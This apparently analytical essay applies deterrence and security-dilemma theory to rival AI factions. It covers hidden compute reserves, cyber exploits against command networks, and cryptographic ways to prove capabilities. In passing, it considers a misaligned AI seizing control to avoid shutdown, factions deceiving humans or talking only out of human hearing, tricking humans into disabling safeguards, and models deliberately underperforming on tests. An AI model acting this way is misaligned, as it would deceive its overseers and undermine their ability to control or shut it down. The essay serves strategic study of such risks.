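By the same formula, a surviving reserve could give the AI less reason to fight. If the reserve cut the risk of shutdown to 0.1 per cent per period, cooperation would be worth about 91 periods of reward, and the AI would gain by seizing control only if the cost was below about 8. Schelling's secure missiles similarly give their owner less reason to attack. But humans would have little reason to rely on this. In Saklakov's model, a misaligned AI seizes control only to avoid being shut down. A real one might also want resources or power, and humans would have lost a way to stop it.

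A could try to satisfy both audiences with a reserve that R can't destroy but humans can switch off. R might trick or persuade the humans into switching it off, so the reserve's security would depend on their judgement.

A's audience also affects what it can credibly say. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyzes a speaker whose claims have no direct effect on its payoff and can't be checked by either of two listeners. Suppose A may or may not have a large reserve. Either way, A would claim to have one when speaking privately to R and deny it when speaking privately to humans, so neither has reason to believe it. In public, a lie that helps A with one audience can hurt it with the other.

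For example, suppose A has the reserve, and would gain 5 with R and lose 3 with humans if they believed it did. A does better to admit to the reserve. If A has no reserve, it might lose 4 with R and gain 6 with humans by admitting this, so it would again tell the truth. Both audiences can then believe what A says in public. But if A lost 8 from human alarm instead of 3, it would deny having the reserve whether it had one or not, and neither audience could learn anything from its denials.

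A second audience can also prevent honest communication. Two AI factions that both wanted to avoid a war might speak candidly in private but not with humans listening. Humans who discovered the private conversation would have a new reason to distrust them. More intelligent factions might still have these problems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that bargaining failures caused by private information come from strategic incentives, so general advances in AI may not solve them.

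### When a third AI is watching

Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, describes a similar problem among China, India and Pakistan. In Dawn's *Nuclear triangle*, he writes that two nuclear rivals can feel less secure as both build up their forces, even if each can safely retaliate, and that a triangle is even harder to stabilise. Pakistan measures its needs against India, while India has to consider both China and Pakistan. In Arms Control Wonk (2015), he adds that Russia was helping China compete even though it expected China to become as much of a strategic concern as the United States.

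Suppose A needs 100 units of capacity left after an attack, and that R and a third faction, T, can each destroy 100. A needs 200 units to deter R alone, but 300 to deter both together. If A builds 300 and T stays out, R faces 200 surviving units instead of 100. R may add to its own forces in response, which gives T a reason to do the same.

The rest of the inventory also looks different with other parties watching.

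| Capability | Humans also watching | T also watching |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve capacity | Give up visibly, or let humans control a switch | Explain why it is larger than R alone would require |
| Withdrawing services | Leave out services that people rely on | Leave out services that T relies on, or T may side with R |
| Early warning | Show that it doesn't watch for a human shutdown | Show that T gains no warning of R's attacks that R lacks of T's |
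| Locating R's reserves | Humans may want this ability themselves | Giving it up must also reassure T about its own reserves |
| Flaw in R's control systems | Tell the people responsible for repairing it | Make sure T can repair it too |

If T's control systems share the flaw, A would have to warn both factions at the same time. If A told only R, to make it safer, R could repair its own systems and then use the flaw to disarm T in a first strike.

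## Where does the distinction break down for digital capabilities?

Sorting capabilities into retaliatory and disarming works best when each capability serves only one purpose. Schelling accepted that most weapons fall somewhere in between, but even a mixed weapon has a fixed design that an enemy can study. A foothold in a network or a skilled AI model can switch purposes without any visible change, so a rival may know exactly what a faction has and still misjudge what it is for.

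### One intrusion can serve several purposes

In international relations, a *security dilemma* arises when a state makes itself safer in a way that makes others less safe, even if it means them no harm. Ben Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), argues that hacking between states creates the same problem. A country can build a missile at home and aim it when war comes, but to seriously damage a particular network, it usually has to break in beforehand, study the system and write code to suit it. A government must start this work in peacetime whether it plans to strike first or wants only the option of retaliating.

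Buchanan quotes Michael Rogers, then director of the US National Security Agency, on states that break into networks to "generate options and capabilities for themselves". A government that discovers such an intrusion has to guess whether it is preparation for a possible conflict or the first stage of an attack.

Governments also break into other networks to defend their own. Buchanan describes an NSA operation, revealed in documents Edward Snowden leaked, against a group of Chinese hackers the agency called BYZANTINE CANDOR. The NSA's defenders asked the agency's hackers to find out more about the group. The NSA hackers got into the machines the group was using as stepping stones, and then into five of the computers from which it launched its intrusions. They found information about future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials, and the source code of new hacking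 tools. This helped the defenders prepare for future intrusions.

If the Chinese operators had noticed the NSA, they would have had little reason to believe it was there only to protect American networks. Buchanan points out that the attacks that wiped computers at Aramco, Sony and Sands Casino needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does. Modern War Institute's *Ben Buchanan, The Cybersecurity Dilemma* notes that intentions can change overnight, so even a correct guess about an intruder's intentions may not stay correct.

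A digital threat can provoke a response without endangering a state's existence, which answers an objection that *The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell* discusses. The objection, that digital threats aren't existential, is even weaker for an AI faction, since a rival inside its network might be able to delete or corrupt the faction itself.

A faction should therefore classify early warning by where it comes from. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, observes that states have reason to penetrate each other's nuclear command networks for intelligence in peacetime and for counterforce in war. R can treat A's warning as defensive if it comes from sensors outside R's systems, but if it comes from a foothold in the network that controls R's retaliation, R has to treat it as a disarming capability, whatever A intends.

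### Finding a flaw helps both repair and attack

In 2026 the British government tried out frontier AI models on its own software. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes this work, which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology led together. According to Intertek's *Putting Frontier AI to the Test* (2026), teams spent a month scanning code from nine government organisations to deal with weaknesses before an attacker found them. They did not simulate attacks on networks.

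The exercise was defensive because the teams scanned the government's own code and used the results to protect it. The same scan of somebody else's code would have produced a list of flaws to exploit. If an AI faction reveals that it can find and repair flaws in its own software, a rival running similar software learns that the faction can probably find flaws there too.

Even a repair that A makes only to defend itself can shift the balance. If A and R share a flaw and A quietly repairs only its own copy, A gains a possible means of disarming R, whose copy is still flawed.

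AI companies face a similar difficulty with their customers, because a request for help with a software flaw may come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, which means OpenAI is judging the person as well as the request. A faction's rival would have to judge an opponent it distrusts in the same way.

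Tools can also be stolen. Sebenius (2017) describes a worldwide ransomware attack that was believed to use tools stolen from the NSA, the second in two months. If a third faction stole A's tools, R could not predict their use from A's intentions.

### Punishment may hit the rival's command systems

A faction that threatens to cut off a rival's services should exclude those the rival's forces need, but it may not know which ones they are.

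In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten command, communication and intelligence systems that also serve nuclear forces. He calls this problem *entanglement*. Russia Matters' *Entanglement* explains that Russian strategists think NATO's long-range precision weapons depend on satellites, and that Russia would be bound to exploit this weakness even in a non-nuclear war. But some of the satellites that either side might attack also serve nuclear forces, including some communication satellites that help the United States or Russia control its missile submarines. An attack meant to weaken a conventional bombing campaign could therefore interfere with nuclear retaliation.

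Acton identifies two ways this can lead to escalation, apart from the usual fear of losing one's weapons. In *misinterpreted warning*, the victim takes an attack on a shared system as preparation for a nuclear strike. In the *damage-limitation window*, the victim may fear that further attacks will leave it unable to limit the damage if a nuclear war breaks out, and so feel pressure to act while it still can.

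An AI faction could easily make this mistake. In a constructed example, R runs its services from 50 data centres, five of which also carry the orders for its retaliatory forces. A does not know which five. It answers a provocation by disabling ten data centres at random to disrupt R's payments. The chance that it hits at least one of the five is about 69 per cent.

Schelling's case for limited retaliation depends on the victim not mistaking a small punitive strike for the start of a disarming one. Here R could make that mistake, because its payments and part of its command network would fail at the same moment. R could reduce the danger by moving its command systems to separate facilities, but it might prefer not to if it expected the shared facilities to make A afraid of attacking any of them.

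### Good defences can make a first strike safer

Missile defence is the standard example of a protective weapon that can alarm an enemy. Lindsay lists it as a slight extra layer of protection for both weapons and cities. It makes a country's retaliation more certain when it protects weapons, but using it to protect cities makes the enemy's retaliation less painful.

Suppose R has 100 missiles and A can intercept 20. If R strikes first, 80 get through, so the defence does little for A. If A strikes first and destroys 85 of R's missiles on the ground, it can intercept the remaining 15. The defence is therefore far more useful to A if A strikes first, because R can then no longer hold A's population hostage, in Schelling's sense.

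Digital defences can work in the same way. Suppose R has ten routes into A's network and needs only one to do serious harm, while A's defences have an 80 per cent chance of stopping each attempt. If R uses all ten, it has about an 89 per cent chance of getting through. If A first disables eight of the ten routes in a surprise attack, R's chance falls to 36 per cent. Without the defences, R could still count on doing serious harm through either of the remaining two.

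*Digital Strangelove* (Lindsay 2020) recommends that governments advertise the redundancy and resilience of their nuclear command systems to potential adversaries. This fits the rule because it shows that an attack on those systems would not prevent retaliation. A government could do this and still leave its cities open to attack. An AI faction would find it harder to protect its means of retaliation while leaving other assets exposed, because its data centres and stored copies are both its means of retaliation and what R would threaten to destroy. Dispersed copies make A's retaliation more certain, but they also give A less to fear from R's. An escrow arrangement that let R shut off some of A's computing would only partly offset this.

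### General ability is easy to redirect

A navy that shows off a missile submarine reveals little about its skill at finding enemy submarines. But an AI faction that shows general skill at software, mathematics or planning may reveal much more about its ability to attack, because the same system could switch to offense as soon as its instructions changed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well general models can attack simulated networks called *cyber ranges*. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network in three of ten attempts. No model had completed the attack before. AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released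 in 2026 would solve it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

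Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI gave them only this objective. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

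The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks.
- Security software ran automatically, but no human or AI team responded to the intrusion.
- One group of Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to put further out of reach.

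Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

For a faction deciding what to reveal, the breadth of the skill matters as much as the success rate. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both general-purpose language models, drew on cryptography, network protocols and operating system internals. A faction that displayed these skills while repairing its own network would also show its rival something about its ability to attack.

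How much the rival learns depends on how strongly the two abilities are correlated. Suppose R thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A can break into its control network, and A then solves a difficult defensive problem in public. If any faction that could break in would also solve the problem, but only 30 per cent of the others would, R should raise its estimate to about 27 per cent. If the two abilities were unrelated, R's estimate would stay at 10 per cent.

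Fast progress makes any such estimate outdated. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in a set of attacks on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rival that had carefully measured a faction running the older model would have underestimated that faction after an upgrade. A rival that knows this might assume that the faction can already do more than it has shown.

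### How severe is the resulting dilemma?

Robert Jervis used two variables to work out when the security dilemma is most dangerous. One is whether attacking is easier than defending. The other is whether the weapons and policies that protect a state look different from those it would need for an attack. Together they give four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
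|---|---|---|
| **Offence looks like defence** | Most dangerous, because a state that arms for safety looks like an aggressor and attacking may pay | Fear remains, but states can become safe without greatly endangering others |
| **Offence looks different** | Peaceful states can recognise one another, but aggression may still pay | Safest |

Digital capabilities mostly belong in the top row. Their column is harder to determine, partly because Jervis asked two questions about the advantage of offence. The first is how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends. The median attack cost $168, which suggests that offence is cheap, but nobody was defending Zero Energy while the models attacked it. In 2019, Lindsay thought that monitoring and counterintelligence could favour the defender of a complex, high-value target. Current models would make attackers much more capable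 than the ones he had in mind, but a faction could also use the models to monitor its own network.

Jervis's second question is whether a side with a given set of weapons does better to strike first or to wait. An exploit that may soon stop working favours striking first, while widely dispersed copies and several independent ways to retaliate favour waiting.

Jervis treated nuclear deterrence as equivalent to an advantage for defence because neither side gained by starting a large missile attack, even though nobody could stop one. By the same reasoning, a faction has more reason to build survivable forces and show them when its other capabilities are ambiguous.

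Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, ask a related question about *dual-use* technology, which has both military and civilian uses. They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and sorted them by two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look closely at a technology with low distinguishability, and if it is also highly integrated, a close look is likely to expose other secrets.

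Long-range rockets show that the first property can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet space programme and military used the same boosters and launch facilities. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch centres, while the military was putting its missiles in hardened silos. The Americans could now tell the two apart from a distance and dropped their demand for inspections, which made it easier to agree on limits.

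By contrast, military spacecraft became harder to tell from civilian ones during the 1970s, and the American and Soviet governments came to depend on satellites for many more purposes. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and the Americans had no good way to prove that it wasn't a weapon. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

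Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. They place cyber weapons in it, along with drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and later space technology. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone too. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about verifying an AI agreement, since the access that reassures one side can also show it where the other is vulnerable.

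The distinction between civilian and military systems differs from the rule's distinction between retaliating and disarming. A server that handles payments is civilian, but A could use it for either purpose, while a purely military system might serve only for retaliation. Either distinction can therefore break down without the other, although for digital capabilities both often do.

| Condition for trouble | Do digital capabilities meet it? |
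|---|---|
| Offence has the advantage | Probably, where nobody is watching the network; uncertain against skilled defenders |
| Offence looks like defence | Yes for network access and general skill; less so for stored copies and sensors outside R's systems |
| Military use looks like civilian use | Yes for most software and computing capacity |
| Inspection exposes other secrets | Yes, because the same systems do many jobs |

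### Distinctions that might survive

A faction might still be able to separate some of its capabilities by target, speed of effect, reversibility or placement.

The target matters most for finished weapons. Buchanan notes that attackers can't easily retarget a digital capability once they have tailored it to a network. Code that disrupts one kind of payment system would probably do nothing to R's command network, so A could keep such code for retaliation without threatening to disarm R. Entanglement weakens this distinction if the payment system shares equipment with R's forces. The skill of the agent that wrote the code also weakens it, because the agent could write other code for a different target.

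*Speed* seems to offer a cleaner test. A disarming strike has to disable most of R's forces before R can respond, but punishment can take weeks. If A stopped supplying goods that R has in stock, the harm would build slowly, and R would have plenty of time to retaliate if A turned out to be planning something worse. Lindsay points out that most digital operations also take a long time, but much of that time goes into gaining access and preparing, and an intruder that has already done this could cause damage at once. Slowness reassures R only if A can't speed the attack up. Running down a stockpile meets that condition better than a program with a built-in delay, because A could remove the delay.

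*Reversibility* is much less useful, because a disarming attack doesn't have to be permanent. If R's forces are down for an hour, A may need only that hour to destroy them. The exploit in Schneider and colleagues' wargame might have stopped working at any time, yet most teams that had it used it once the stakes rose. A reversible attack could even be more tempting, because A might think it could undo the damage if the crisis passed. Reversibility does make punishment less destructive and perhaps easier to threaten. For example, a faction might encrypt R's data and keep the key, or suspend a service that it could later restore.

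*Placement* helps the most. A foothold inside R's command network gives A access to that network, whatever A says about it, while a stored copy in A's own facilities or a scan of A's own code does not. A could keep its defensive and retaliatory capabilities out of R's command systems, and R could put those systems on separate equipment so that an attack on its services would not reach them. The Soviet Union's change in how it based its rockets had a similar effect.

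Distance once helped separate a navy's ability to defend from its ability to attack. In 1922 Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet could defend its home waters but was too weak to defeat the Americans far from them. Distance doesn't limit digital attacks in this way, so a capability that A keeps at home may still reach R within seconds if R's systems are connected. R can infer what A has prepared from where A places its capabilities, but can infer much less about what A could do next.

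Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where states can't limit a technology, they may do better to limit behaviour. Two AI factions could agree to stay out of each other's command networks while keeping their general skills. Neither would have to open all its software to inspection, but a faction might not discover an intrusion until the intruder had used its access to disable the faction's ability to retaliate.

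## Can an AI prove what it has, or what it lacks, without giving it away?

Fearon's point that rivals have an incentive to misrepresent their strength applies to both halves of the rule. A weak faction would claim to have a large reserve, and a faction with a hidden exploit would deny having one. Evidence helps R only if it would be harder for a lying faction to produce than for an honest one.

A can prove that it has an exploit by demonstrating one. Proving that it has none is harder, because someone has to rule out every place where A might have hidden one.

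### Brandishing

The most direct proof is a demonstration. *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (Libicki, 2013) considers whether a country could deter its enemies by showing what it can do to their networks. According to ClearanceJobs (2013), brandishing should declare a capability, suggest that its owner might use it in a particular situation, and indicate that it would really hurt.

In *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing*, Healey (2023) gives examples of how a country could brandish its cyber capability. It could break into a Pentagon system and leave a calling card, or make the lights flicker at a chosen time. It could also mention its capability without describing it, as President Biden did when he reminded Vladimir Putin that the United States had "significant cyber capability."

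Libicki objected to specific demonstrations because of the cyber commitment problem. A general boast avoids that problem but gives the target much less information. *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* (Libicki, 2018) points out that skill at hacking doesn't guarantee a way into any particular network. Both sides may also be unsure how long the victim would take to recover, which largely determines the damage.

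Libicki thinks this uncertainty weakens the threat. Leaders considering aggression tend to be optimists and can tell themselves that a digital attack will fail. If two threats have the same expected damage, the more predictable one should deter better. He also argues that in the long run a digital threat is worth no more than the cost of protecting against it. If an attack would do 100 units of damage to R, but R could secure its network for 10, A's leverage falls to about 10 once R has had time to do so.

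### Sacrificing one exploit to suggest others

Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, argue that a challenger can gain from giving up an exploit. In their scenario, the challenger privately tells its opponent's leaders about an unknown flaw in their systems, perhaps with directions to the faulty code, and makes its demands at the same time. The opponent can repair the flaw, but it has learned something about the quality of the challenger's arsenal. Giving up a valuable weapon also shows resolve, and the choice of weapon indicates how much the challenger cares about the dispute. Because the exchange is private, the opponent can give way without public embarrassment.

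Some think the opponent can be fairly sure that a faction's remaining exploits are at least as damaging as the one it revealed. That inference depends on what a bluffer with no other exploits would do. In a hypothetical example, an exploit is worth 30 to a faction that has no others and 5 to a faction with ten like it.

- If being believed is worth 20, the well-armed faction gains 15 by sacrificing an exploit, while the bluffer would lose 10. R can treat the sacrifice as good evidence.
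- If being believed is worth 40, both gain, and R can't tell them apart.

So the signal is least reliable when the stakes are highest, since a desperate faction will give up its last exploit too.

Neuman and Poznansky also acknowledge the risks that several exploits may depend on the same way in, so one repair could disable them all, and that the opponent may misunderstand the message. Under the rule, A would also have to choose carefully which flaw to reveal. Revealing a flaw in R's payment system suggests that A can punish R, but if A reveals one in R's command network, R learns that A has been looking for ways to disarm it, even though A has just helped R to close one of them.

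### How long a disclosed flaw keeps working

Healey accepts that a capability starts to lose its value once disclosed, but thinks scholars exaggerate how fast this happens. Developers took two weeks to fix Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. Nearly a year later, about a quarter or more of downloads of the software still contained it. Two years after the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks, more than a million machines were still vulnerable to the exploit those attacks used. He also cites a RAND analysis of 5.2 million attempted attacks, 66 per cent of which used flaws at least five years old.

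A threat that fades over months could outlast a crisis. But Healey concedes that a narrow, well-defended target can respond much faster than the average organisation, which needs 75 days to contain a breach it has detected. R's command network is presumably such a target.

AI had made software flaws much easier to find by 2026, but repair was uneven. According to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with help from Claude Mythos Preview. Open-source projects, which often depend on a few maintainers, had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them by May, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

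The backlog was still there in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 5,276 distinct flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, and that maintainers had fixed 217 of them. These figures leave out a lot of repair work. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patch their own software without appearing in the ledger.

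Attackers have become faster as well. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the model turning publicly known flaws into working exploits without human help, given little more than a reference number and the code change that fixed the flaw. Skilled researchers used to need days or weeks to write each exploit. Publishing a fix can therefore help an attacker target everyone who hasn't installed it.

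An AI faction that controls its own software is more like Mozilla than a volunteer project, so R could quickly fix a flaw in its command network. Healey's argument is weakest for exploits against that network and strongest for exploits against services that run on software R doesn't maintain. The latter are more likely to be retaliatory, and A would lose less by revealing them, which supports the rule. The drawback is that other parties may run the same software.

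### Publishing a commitment

A faction can also use a *hash function* to prove that it has a file without showing it. The function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file, or find a second file that produces the same string.

Suppose A wants to put on record that it has 40 stored copies of its software, but doesn't want R to know the number yet.

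1. A writes "40 copies" in a file and adds a long random string.
2. A hashes the file and publishes the result.
3. Months later, A publishes the file. R hashes it and checks that the two results match.

Without the random string, R could hash "1 copies", "2 copies" and so on until it found the match. In a *commitment scheme* like this, the receiver learns nothing from the first message, and the sender can't change its answer before the second (*Computational Extensive-Form Games*, 2015).

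Anthropic used this method when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Most of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues published hashes of the reports and exploits they could not safely describe. They promised to release each document within 135 days of telling the affected party. By November the ledger held 7,349 commitments. Anthropic shows only a hash and a date until it has notified the maintainer, then adds the severity. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of flaw.

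A commitment proves very little before its owner opens it. Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that the files "could be empty". In June, the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings had not appeared by Anthropic's 90-day deadline, although the original promise had allowed another 45 days. A dishonest faction could commit to thousands of files and open only the impressive ones. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that a withdrawn entry in its ledger keeps its hash and date, which makes such selective opening easier to notice.

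R could learn more from a commitment by choosing which files A has to open. If A commits to 100 exploits and only half of them work, the chance that five chosen at random all work is about 3 per cent. If all five do work, A would lose them but convince R that most of the other 95 were real. A would have to agree to the draw beforehand, and R would have to check that A hadn't committed to the same exploit many times under slightly different descriptions.

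### Proving that an exploit works without showing it

Suppose A claims that it can read a sealed switch inside one of R's machines. R tests this 20 times, each time tossing a coin, setting the switch up or down accordingly, and asking A which it is. A guesser would have less than one chance in a million of being right every time, so R is convinced if A makes no mistakes. A has told R only the results of R's own coin tosses.

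In practice, R would watch the machine during the test and might see how A got in. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this by replacing the live machine with a calculation. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Checking a proof can take milliseconds even if the original computation took hours, according to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026).

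*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, gives a small example. A program takes two secret numbers and publishes their sum. A user who enters 2 and 3 can prove that the program ran correctly and produced 5. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

For an exploit, the secret number becomes a secret input that makes a program misbehave.

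1. A and R agree on a copy of the program and on what counts as a breach, such as sending one user's password to another.
2. A runs the program on its secret input and records every step.
3. Software turns the program's rules into a large set of equations. They have a solution only if some input leads to a breach.
4. A proves that it knows a solution, without showing it.

*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) did this for real software. Its hardest case was Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library disclosed in 2014. A computer could ask a server to send back a short message while claiming it was much longer, and the server would fill the gap with whatever was next in its memory, including other people's passwords. The proof covered 1.3 million steps of computation and took about 37 hours, and the two sides had to exchange 460 gigabytes of data. The proof for a simpler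 flaw, in the FFmpeg video software, took 82 minutes. Both flaws were already public and had fixes.

The Heartbleed proof hid even the fact that the flaw involved these requests, but it revealed an upper limit on the amount of computation and some information about the types of instruction involved. The statement being proved leaks more, because once R knows that a particular program contains an exploitable flaw, it can search that program for it.

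In March 2026, Google researchers announced a method that would let a future quantum computer use far fewer resources to break the encryption that protects many cryptocurrencies. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that they published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the design, so that others could check the claim without learning how to carry out the attack. Symbolic Software (2026) thought this was a reasonable use of the technique in principle. By early June, other researchers had reproduced the hidden designs and improved on them, according to PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026).

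Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result than Google's. Google's program simulated a secret design on 9,024 random inputs and counted the resources the design used. Trail of Bits found bugs that let a design skip part of the count and break the rules of quantum computing. Google's checking software then accepted a proof that the job needed none of the most resource-intensive operations, where Google had reported at least 2.1 million. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs still require trust, now in programming languages, compilers and proof software instead of scientific experts. A faction that is good at finding software flaws, the skill it would be trying to prove, would also be good at forging the proof.

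Even a sound proof covers only the agreed copy of the program. To attack R's command network, A would also need to know which version it runs and have a way to reach it. Blockchains are an exception, because the proof follows the same rules as the live system, so the attack would work on the live system too. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes proofs that publish the state of a blockchain before and after an attack while hiding the steps between.

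### Asking somebody else to check

An AI could let an outsider test its capabilities and report only the verdict. Anthropic has done something like this with the flaws Mythos found in open-source software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company and six independent security firms assessed 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed more than 90 per cent.

A verdict like that depends on the sample and on who judges it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used cURL software, received 45 reports from Anthropic's project. Infosecurity Magazine reports that of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor. His batch may have been a different mix from the one the firms assessed, but R would have the same difficulty deciding how much to infer from a tester's success rate.

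The tester also learns A's secrets and might leak them, lose them to a thief or side with R. Two AI factions may struggle to find a tester they both trust. A human institute would have its own interest in what A can do, and a third faction might want to keep the tools.

### Disclosure with conditions

Sometimes A would be willing to show R everything if it could be sure that R wouldn't take advantage. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) starts with an example of two countries disputing a territory. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. If Country 1 thinks the army is likely enough to be weak, it makes a stingy offer. A strong Country 2 rejects the offer, and they fight.

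Country 2 could prevent the war by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places contains its weak point. Suppose Country 1 would gain 10 by attacking the right place and lose 15 by attacking the wrong one. If it has to guess, an attack is worth −2.5 on average, so it holds back, but after an inspection it would know where to attack and could gain 10. A strong Country 2 may therefore refuse the inspection that would have averted the war.

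DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution has each side act through a program that can read the other's program. A's program releases A's information only if R's program will release R's and then carry out the agreed deal. Otherwise, A's program withholds the information and punishes R. They prove that with such programs, every efficient outcome can be an equilibrium, provided each side gets at least as much as it could secure while the others were punishing it.

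The programs could get stuck in a loop, since A's waits for R's and R's waits for A's. Having each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε breaks the loop. This makes each program slightly exploitable, but with ε at 1 per cent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game.

Reading a program could reveal the secrets the program is meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents might put copies of themselves in a "secure box", where the copies could inspect each other and report only what their programs allow. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the box would delete its contents.

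They say that no current AI system or human institution could meet their assumptions. Each agent would have to prove that the code it showed governed its behaviour, and agents trained by different developers might not understand each other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that revealing source code may be impractical. In early experiments cited in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), language-model agents that could read each other's code sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived.

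Mutual transparency doesn't guarantee peace either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that if a pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium of the original game, it remains one however well the players can read each other's programs. Mutual attack is such an equilibrium in Schelling's surprise-attack game, so two factions that could read each other perfectly might still both attack.

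| Method | What R learns | What A loses | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A could do this once | The exploit, if R finds the flaw | Whether it would work again |
| Sacrificed exploit | One flaw in full | That exploit, and any that share its way in | How many others A has |
| Hash commitment | A had some file on a certain date | Nothing until A opens it | What the file contains |
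| Zero-knowledge proof | A can exploit an agreed program | Some secrecy, because R knows where to search | Whether A can reach R's live system |
| Outside tester | The tester's verdict | Whatever the tester leaks | Whether A showed everything it had |
| Conditional disclosure | What A agreed to release | Little, if R's commitment holds | Whether the code A showed is the code it runs |

### Proving that something isn't there

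R could test A's reserve by sending it puzzles. If each puzzle takes one unit of computing capacity an hour to solve, and A returns 1,000 answers within the hour, A can use at least 1,000 units, though some may be borrowed. A doesn't have to reveal where they are. But the test can't show that A has only 1,000 units, since A could leave others idle. Tests of skill have the same limit, because a model may deliberately underperform.

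The cryptographic methods don't solve this problem. A could commit to a full list of its tools and prove, without showing the list, that nothing on it would work against R's command network, but it couldn't prove that the list was complete.

In writing about inspection against surprise attack, Schelling distinguished positive from negative evidence. An inspector who searches the sky and finds no bombers has negative evidence that an attack isn't under way, while one who can see the bombers parked at their bases has positive evidence, which is much more convincing. A country that wants to reassure its enemy should therefore show where its forces are, instead of inviting the enemy to search places where they aren't.

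A search that finds nothing is especially weak evidence when the opponent knows where the inspectors will look. Suppose R thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A has a disarming exploit, then searches 80 per cent of A's machines and finds nothing. R's estimate should fall to about 8 per cent if A would have stored the exploit on a machine chosen at random, but it should stay at 30 per cent if A would certainly have put it on a machine R couldn't search.

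Positive evidence would require A to account for all its capacity. If R knew that A had 1,000 units and could verify that 950 were busy with harmless work, only 50 could be preparing an attack. But the rule requires A to keep a reserve whose location R doesn't know. An exploit takes up very little space, so A could easily hide the means of disarming R in the same reserve that proves it can retaliate. Even a complete inventory would cover only the tools A already has, and a skilled faction could write new ones soon afterward.

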